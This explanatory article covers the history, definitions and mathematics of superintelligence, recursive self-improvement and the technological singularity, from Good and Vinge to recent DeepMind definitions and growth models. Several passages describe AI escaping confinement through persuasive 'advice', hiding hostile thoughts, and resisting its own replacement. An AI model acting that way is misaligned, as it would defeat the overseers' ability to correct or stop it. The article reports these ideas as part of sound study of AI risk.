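# Artificial superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and the technological singularity: what the terms mean and why some expect an existential risk

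## Where the ideas came from

Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human ability across virtually all intellectual tasks. It would be far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system about as capable as a typical human across most such tasks. One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, with or without people taking part. If that process produced years of progress in months or less, it would be an intelligence explosion. The "technological singularity" is the popular name for the supposed period of runaway change, though writers use the term in several senses.

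Some researchers and philosophers think such a process could end in human extinction, because people might lose the ability to correct or stop systems far more capable than themselves. Others expect the process never to start, or to gradually stop. The main ideas behind the argument date from the 1950s and 1960s, when the most impressive programs played draughts and proved theorems from school geometry.

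### How developers build and run an AI model

Most of the systems at issue today are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. Such a model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns an input, such as text, into an output. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, a computer feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The computer compares those probabilities with what comes next in the passage, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. After trillions of fragments, a network that began by producing gibberish can continue a legal brief or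 a computer program.

Developers then train the model on tasks. The model attempts a maths problem or a coding job many times, a grader (a person, an automatic checker or another model) scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the data, the scoring and the procedure, but they don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, and they have to test the model to learn how it behaves. This is the source of much of the worry about misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

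All of this takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. A common rule of thumb is that the first stage of training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment of text. A network with 100 billion weights trained on ten trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get out of a given amount of compute. If a new training method reaches the same test scores with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, even on the same chips. New chips require factories, electricity and years of lead time, whereas a company can use a software improvement almost at once. A company whose model needs half as much compute per task can run twice as many copies on the machines it already owns, which is rather like hiring more workers. Recent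 models of self-improvement rely on this relation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as L = CA, where the amount of AI labour (L) is compute (C) multiplied by efficiency (A).

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that reads its output for commands, such as running code, opening a web page or editing a file. The program carries out the commands and feeds the results back to the model, and this repeats until the task is done or something stops it. An agent with a code editor and access to a computing cluster can write training code, launch an experiment, read the results and change the code, which are steps in building the next AI model.

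### Turing and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long. He said so in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. In another warning that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought that even then the species would feel "greatly humbled".

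I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, discussed the idea that machines would design their own successors in three papers. The earliest, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), began as a lecture at an IBM laboratory. Good asked his audience to suppose that engineers built one good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and set it to work designing a better one. He said an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

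In the same lecture, Good said he suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it came close to some critical size, so there would be only a short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many. He valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Three years later, Good (1962) set out the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby for many times the expense, and then one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and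 suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Later writers quote a passage from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", then made three claims that are easy to confuse with one another.

One claim is that such a machine could exist. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and he expected it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". That was a good guess about the technology but not about the date. The definition doesn't support this claim, which needs evidence about brains and computers.

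Another is that the machine could design better machines. Good did give an argument for this. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdoes every person at all intellectual activities also outdoes every human machine designer. The claim nearly follows from the definition, but even the best designer in the world may be unable to come up with a better design.

Good then claimed that human intelligence would fall far behind, because there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". For that to happen, the improvements have to continue and add up. Someone could accept that an ultraintelligent machine would design a somewhat better successor and still expect each further step to be smaller or slower than the last. Good gave no argument for "unquestionably", and most of the later dispute is about whether an explosion is certain.

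Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reprints the whole paragraph, in which Good also finds it curious that people so seldom make this point outside science fiction. He was not a pessimist, at least in print, and the same paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

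### From Solomonoff to Bostrom

Ray Solomonoff (1985), an American AI researcher, expressed the idea mathematically in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He laid out a series of milestones that ended with a machine many times as capable as the entire computer science community. One milestone was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and he acknowledged that nobody had built one. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat had not got his program Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

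In Solomonoff's growth model, the cost of computing halves every four years as long as the research community stays the same size. Once artificial researchers join the community, costs fall faster, and the same budget buys still more of them. His equations give an infinitely large research community after a finite time, about 11 years under one set of assumptions. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that point, and claimed only a growth factor of at least 100. He also observed that training the first very intelligent machine costs a great deal but transferring the contents of its memory to the next one costs very little, which is true of language models now.

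The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word to the creation of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had described runaway growth in machine intelligence without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

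Vinge doubted that anyone could confine a superintelligent machine. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have years of its own time to think up "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He also doubted that bans would work, because every advance in automation brings a military or commercial advantage, and a law against the technology would only let someone else develop it first. He named human extinction as one possible outcome. His case rests on analogy and on a view of how competitors behave, and he admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for the period after the singularity.

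An exchange on an internet mailing list in November 1996 concerned the weak point in Good's reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, replied with an argument based only on computing power. He supposed that it doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers themselves run on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … is four years, by which time computing power is infinite and can overcome a problem of any difficulty. This reply assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research, an assumption to which Hanson's objection applies equally.

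Five years later, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked how to give a "seed" AI, one designed to improve itself, goals that would survive drastic changes to its own workings. He argued that designers should be cautious in the way bridge engineers are. They should assume that the AI will rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours and can hide hostile thoughts, since a method that copes with those conditions should cope with easier ones. He thus treated the choice of goals, to which Good had given one sentence, as a technical problem to solve before runaway self-improvement began. Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's work of that year. Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

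Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the subject in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which presented the singularity as the continuation of long trends in computing. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, regretted in *The Singularity* (2010) that academic philosophers had mostly avoided the subject. He rewrote Good's reasoning as numbered premises with a conclusion, so that a critic has to say which premise is false. His quotation of Good stops just before the condition about docility. Chalmers was cautious about timing because he thought that software was the main obstacle and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

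Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examined at book length the routes to a machine that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field, and the difficulty of controlling one. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* did not consider the book deeply original. It described the book's contribution as applying analytic philosophy to a "messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic life. But the book reached readers well outside those margins, including the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, who treated it as important, Stephen Hawking, who echoed its warning, and Elon Musk, who recommended it on Twitter.

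Most of these authors gave dates. The dates for Yudkowsky and Kurzweil come from Chalmers's report of them, and a modern transcriber calculated Solomonoff's from the intervals in his essay.

| Author and year | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in roughly 13 to 30 years |
| Good, 1962 | Explosive development around 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 |
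| Solomonoff, 1985 | Human-level problem solving in several fields between 2001 and 2055 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity by 2021 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but a surprise before 2040 |

The dates Good and Yudkowsky gave have passed, and what they predicted has not happened. This is a reason to doubt such forecasts, especially those based on hardware trends, as Yudkowsky's was. Chalmers already distrusted that method. The missed dates matter less for Good's reasoning about machines that design machines, which doesn't include a date.

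### From speculation to company plans

For decades these arguments were about imaginary machines, but AI has since done some of the work of building AI. Ord lists a 2016 project that used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and a 2022 project that used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic. By 2026 AI was also helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them step by step.

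Ord reports that the leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI system design and build its successor, which they both hope and fear could radically speed up progress. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Leading AI companies now name automated AI research as a goal and publish measurements of how much of this research their own models already do.

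## What counts as superintelligence

AI companies say they want to build AGI or superintelligence, but they don't all mean the same thing by these terms. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), OpenAI also agreed with Microsoft that it would have AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines it by the mental abilities that well-educated people often have, leaving out physical skills and specialised job knowledge. A system could meet this definition and earn nothing, for example if a law kept it off the market.

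Most definitions of superintelligence compare an AI system with people, but they differ on which people, how many at once, how much time those people have and which tasks count.

### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and skill in dealing with people among those fields, as well as creativity in science. Such an intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and it need not be conscious. In his 2014 book, he defined it as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The later definition doesn't specify whether the humans are the best individuals or large groups, and Bostrom put no numbers on "greatly"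 or "virtually all".

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can also do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

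These forms differ in how well they handle problems that can't be divided up. Pollock's *Superintelligence*, a page of notes on Bostrom's book of that name, quotes his description of problems whose parts depend on each other in such complicated ways that nobody can check one step of the solution without the rest. A loosely organised collective might never solve them. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of general relativity, which ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent.

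Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. Wilks found this odd, because processors had become enormously faster without that by itself making AI any better. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), partly supports Wilks. It notes that giving a brute-force search more compute fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. But Bostrom's claim doesn't require speed alone to produce quality. A human-level mind running a thousand times faster than a person could spend a thousand years of its own time on AI research in each calendar year, which might or might not be enough to find a better design.

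### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without using people as the standard. They looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common, settled on the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that into a formula.

In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time. If the coins have a strong bias, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter argue that nearly any game, puzzle or problem fits this pattern. The score is

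Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the symbols mean the following.

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
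- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.
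- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests already depend on it. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

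A specialized system scores poorly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible weighted average score, though a specialist can beat it in a particular environment. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and simpler ones as more probable. After each observation, it updates those probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. It tries unfamiliar actions only when the information is likely to increase its later reward.

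Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or a machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness acknowledged that the definition isn't straightforward to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score well, because much of the human brain specialises in information from human senses.

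The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and a different weighting could rank agents differently. Complexity depends somewhat on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount. Theorists usually treat this dependence as harmless, but Genewein and colleagues think it may matter in practice. They also accept that average performance across all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in ours.

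The formula also doesn't measure speed. Because the agent and the environment take turns, a slow agent and a fast one that choose the same actions get the same score, so a pure speed superintelligence would score no higher than a person. Genewein and colleagues use the score, without applying it literally, to support the idea that human-level intelligence is one point on a continuum with a theoretical maximum.

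### Percentiles and the 2010 bar

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are. It gives these examples.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT |
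| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None yet; this would be ASI |

From level 2 up, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A system that translates Latin, for example, is compared with the median Latin reader, because most adults can't translate Latin at all. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues didn't specify the tasks or the share of them a system must pass, but they expected that share to be very high and probably below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed several degrees of generality. According to *Defining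 AI Agents* (2026), they criticized the original scheme for having only two, "narrow" and "general".

Level 5 requires a system to beat every individual, which is easier than beating people who work together. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "superintelligence" for systems capable of intellectual feats that no collection of humans could match. Genewein and colleagues also use groups as the standard, defining ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. They define AGI as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

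Genewein and colleagues illustrate their standard for ASI with a hypothetical contest. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would have to beat them reliably in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Against 20,000 experts, it would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work within one year. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level in everything, but no higher, would arguably be superintelligent too, and they place it between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

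### Four hard cases

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, beats the world's top scientists at that one task. It is the easiest case to rule out, because every definition here requires ability across a broad range of tasks. Whether the other cases count as superintelligence depends more on which definition is used.

| Case | Bostrom (2014) | Legg-Hutter score | Morris and colleagues | Genewein and colleagues |
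|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | Very low | Superhuman but narrow | No |
| A large corporation | No, but it has collective intelligence | Unknown | Not an AI system | No |
| A million human-level copies | Yes, if they work together well enough | Higher only if they choose better actions together | Competent AGI, taken singly | Yes, if they beat the experts |
| A model that proves theorems but fails ordinary work | No | Unknown | Superhuman at some tasks, lower overall | No |

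A large corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could do. Bostrom excluded companies in 1998 because they aren't intellects and do much worse than one person in many fields. By 2014 he had a category called "collective superintelligence", but he reserved it for systems far more powerful than any existing human group. AISafety.info adds that a company can't write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. Genewein and colleagues treat a large corporation as roughly the level a superintelligence must exceed.

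Suppose someone runs a million copies of a system as capable as an ordinary person. Working at human speed, they would do 200,000 years of work in about ten weeks. If they worked separately, they would mainly help with problems where one lucky attempt is enough and someone can recognise it. They could do more by dividing the work, and copies with the same goal would avoid some of the conflicts found in human organisations. Bostrom calls such a group a "copy clan". Genewein and colleagues allow millions of instances to count as a single ASI, but those instances still have to outperform the experts. Extra copies may not help if the problem takes an insight beyond all of them.

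The theorem-proving model is closest to the systems of late 2026. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent computer-checkable proof by AI of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. But the best models still do much ordinary research below a professional standard. A model like this isn't superintelligent under any definition that requires superiority in virtually all domains. Whether it is even AGI depends on how many ordinary tasks it fails. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

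### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Long before there were language models, psychologists disagreed about whether intelligence is one general ability or several. Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he called the shared factor *g*. Louis Thurstone instead identified seven primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation and reasoning. Legg and Hutter describe a popular compromise that puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy of more specialised abilities.

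The correlation Spearman found in people needn't hold for machines. Researchers call an AI system "jagged" if it is superhuman at some aspects of a task and subhuman at others (*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, 2026). *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which failed repeatedly at a task involving chess endgames. It could have written a few lines of code to check its positions with a chess library it had already imported, but it kept using the failing method. *Cognitive Dark Matter* attributes this to weak metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. A person who programs that well would probably have tried another method, so experience with people is a poor guide to what such a system will be able to do next.

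In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) respond by replacing the single score with a profile. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and propose testing AI systems and a broad sample of adults on the same tasks. The profile gives the share of people whom the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on nine faculties and below it on the tenth would probably still struggle with some real work. So far this is mostly a plan, because there are large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

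If intelligence has several dimensions, "twice as intelligent" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a scale, and that choice can also change the shape of a growth curve. But the main definitions of superintelligence don't need a scale. A system that is far ahead of people on all ten faculties is ahead under any weighting. The weighting matters for systems that are ahead on some faculties and behind on others, as real systems are. A system could be poor at many things and still be good enough at AI research to speed up progress, so an intelligence explosion might begin before any system met these definitions.

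### The moving human yardstick

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and no agreed list of tasks exists for comparing them. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by stating whom they tested. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues use people with the relevant skill. Both are workable, but a system can pass one test and fail the other.

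Tools complicate the comparison between people and AI systems, because a person with a calculator is better at arithmetic than one without. Burnell and colleagues would give the human participants the same tools as the AI system. Morris and colleagues leave the matter open, but suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. If people are allowed tools, the AI system has to do better to stay ahead as those tools improve.

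Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people match a superintelligence at any task by building one themselves and giving it the task. The 2010 cut-off is meant to prevent this, since they judge that ten years with 2010 technology wouldn't be enough to build an ASI. The cut-off fixes the standard, but nobody can hold the contest, so the evidence would have to be indirect, such as an AI system solving problems on which whole research fields had failed. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is weak evidence of that kind, because only a small community of specialists had worked on the conjecture.

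They also considered calling a system superintelligent if a large group of people could not improve its performance. This standard would rise automatically as people got better tools, but it might be far higher than the 2010 bar. They thought readers would take it to mean that people had become useless, even though someone would still have to direct the system towards results people find worthwhile.

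### What digital minds gain from more compute

A computer program can run on any sufficiently powerful machine, and its operators can pause it, speed it up or copy it exactly. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages over biological brains that follow from this and grow as computers improve.

Speed is the most familiar advantage machines have over people. A language model can read several books in seconds, and extra compute can let a system think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. *Superintelligence 5* reports the estimate in Bostrom's book that electronic components are about ten million times as fast as neurons. This doesn't mean a machine would think ten million times faster, because a large model performs billions of operations for every word it produces.

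The ability to copy AI systems may matter more. Training a human specialist takes decades and produces one specialist, whereas a trained AI system can be duplicated with its memories intact for the cost of running the copy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of compute for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year, through better chips and more efficient software. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This assumes that recent trends continue for a decade, and more advanced systems may need much more compute per task.

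Digital systems can also have far larger working memories than people, and they can share what they learn directly. People have to put what they learn into words, which the listener then has to interpret. Identical AI systems can each calculate how their own experience should change their weights, then average those changes and apply the result to every copy. This sharing has a limit, because a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always reveal what caused the outcome.

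Brains may also have some advantages over machines. They could be more energy-efficient, because analogue computation can in principle use less energy than digital. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks people form deep concepts partly because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know. A machine that exchanges data quickly might never need to compress its knowledge in this way. Language models seem to learn many human concepts from human text, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough.

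### Limits on any intelligence

Even AIXI, with unlimited computing power, would have to learn about its world from observations. A real superintelligence would face more constraints. No signal travels faster than light, a finite region with finite energy can hold only so much information, and erasing information uses energy. Building things and running experiments take time and materials. Accurate simulations could replace some experiments, but living organisms, economies and the weather are difficult to simulate accurately enough. Faster analysis would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

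In forecasts of chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow rapidly, and no instrument measures perfectly. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A more intelligent forecaster might find a better model or better places to measure, but couldn't recover information that nobody had collected.

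Some problems also grow too quickly for faster computers to help much. A plan with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and each further choice doubles the number. In the same amount of time, a computer a million times faster could check every version of a plan with only about 20 more choices. But such limits usually apply to the hardest cases and to exact answers, and clever methods often find good approximate solutions with far less work. Logic sets stricter limits. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

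All of these limits are far above human ability, and Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at the human level, at least if many systems can work together. The limits rule out infinite capability, which some of the equations for runaway progress predict. But we can't tell from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain, or how much power over people its intelligence would give it.

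## What "the singularity" means, in words and in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value, as 1/x does when x is 0. Hardly anyone who predicts a technological singularity expects anything to become infinite. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in use. One was infinite progress, which had few defenders, if any. Another was the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down, which is almost the opposite of what most people mean.

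People most often confuse three of these meanings: a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, a steady acceleration of technology, and an intelligence explosion.

### A horizon, an acceleration and an explosion

For Vinge, the singularity is a limit on prediction, a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had encountered this limit first. They had once set galactic empires millions of years in the future, but later found that even careful extrapolations to the near future ended in "an opaque wall". He attributed the limit to the arrival of minds greater than ours. Without such minds, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

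Kurzweil's singularity is a period of extremely fast technological change. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book, he wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He estimated that the whole twentieth century achieved about as much as twenty years at the pace of 2000, and that the twenty-first would achieve as much as about 20,000 such years. He expected growth to look almost vertical on a graph before 2050, but noted that it would remain mathematically finite. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we are now in the singularity". His meaning was close to Kurzweil's, since he described it as part of "one crazy exponential" curve with no decisive tipping point.

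Good's intelligence explosion has a narrower cause, which is that better designers of machines produce machines that are better designers still.

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, Yudkowsky complained that people mix these three ideas. He thought the moderate versions support each other but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends the historical trend in computing power to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds won't change the trend, which contradicts a strong form of the explosion. They also assume that people can forecast what happens after such minds arrive, which contradicts a strict horizon.

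Each of the three could also happen alone. For example, there can be acceleration without a horizon or an explosion. Human engineers made computing cheaper at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades, without superhuman help, and the trend was regular enough to make forecasting easier.

A prediction horizon doesn't require acceleration. Suppose machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year until it passes the human range, which Sandberg calls a linear takeover. People might be unable to predict what those machines would do, even if the machines never designed anything better than themselves. A horizon may not require AI either. Sandberg describes an economic model by Hamacher in which supply and demand repeatedly reset prices, and in some markets a tiny error in the forecaster's starting figures grows until the forecast is useless.

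An intelligence explosion could follow decades of stagnation if one missing idea had been blocking progress. Its outcome might also be partly predictable, just as a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Vinge himself guessed at life after the singularity, mostly by analogy with how people treat animals, so even he didn't treat it as completely unpredictable.

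History also may not show a steady acceleration. Sandberg reports Robin Hanson's analysis of world economic output over two million years, which fits the data to three eras: hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the first era, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. The growth rate was roughly constant within each era and jumped between them. Kurzweil relied partly on lists of major turning points. Sandberg is wary of such lists because recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic, and because it is easy to choose events that fit the pattern.

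### The growth equation

A common way to model an intelligence explosion is with the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A measures AI capability or efficiency, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p describes how strongly the current level of A affects the speed of further improvement. When A doubles, that speed is multiplied by 2^p.

If p is 0, the speed never changes and A rises in a straight line. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so every doubling takes equally long. This is exponential growth, like money at compound interest. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than a straight line but slower than exponential. When p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so their total is finite even though there are infinitely many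 of them. A therefore passes every level before a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.5 per year and p is 1.5. Solving the equation gives 1/√A = 1 − t/4, where t is the time in years. Both sides reach zero at four years, which means A becomes infinite then. The first doubling takes about 1.17 years, the next 0.83, then 0.59 and 0.41, and the infinite series of doublings takes exactly four years in total. The table compares this case with smaller values of p. The last column uses the same rule but lets A improve only once every half-year.

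| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 1.5, in half-year steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 | 6.1 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite | 17.8 |

Most of the growth in the p = 1.5 column comes at the very end. After three of the four years, A is only 16.

Ord shows how p could exceed 1 in a standard economic model of research. In that model, the speed of improvement is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour. λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research and compute is fixed, L rises in proportion to A, so the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. For example, if λ were 0.8 and β were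 0.5, p would be 1.3. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ is larger than β, and judging whether it is requires estimates of the returns to research.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Solomonoff used two equations. In the first, the research community of people and machines grows at a rate equal to spending multiplied by computing power per dollar. In the second, the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Together they mean that a large community grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, so p is 2.

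He calculated the date of the infinity for three levels of spending. At the highest, one year's budget would buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human computer science community, and the infinity comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait only about five times as long, mainly because the machines keep getting cheaper.

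The roboticist Hans Moravec used a simpler model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, the speed becomes infinite at a finite date. If people and computers both add knowledge, growth looks exponential for a long time before it turns sharply upwards, so in this model a long record of exponential growth is no evidence against a later explosion.

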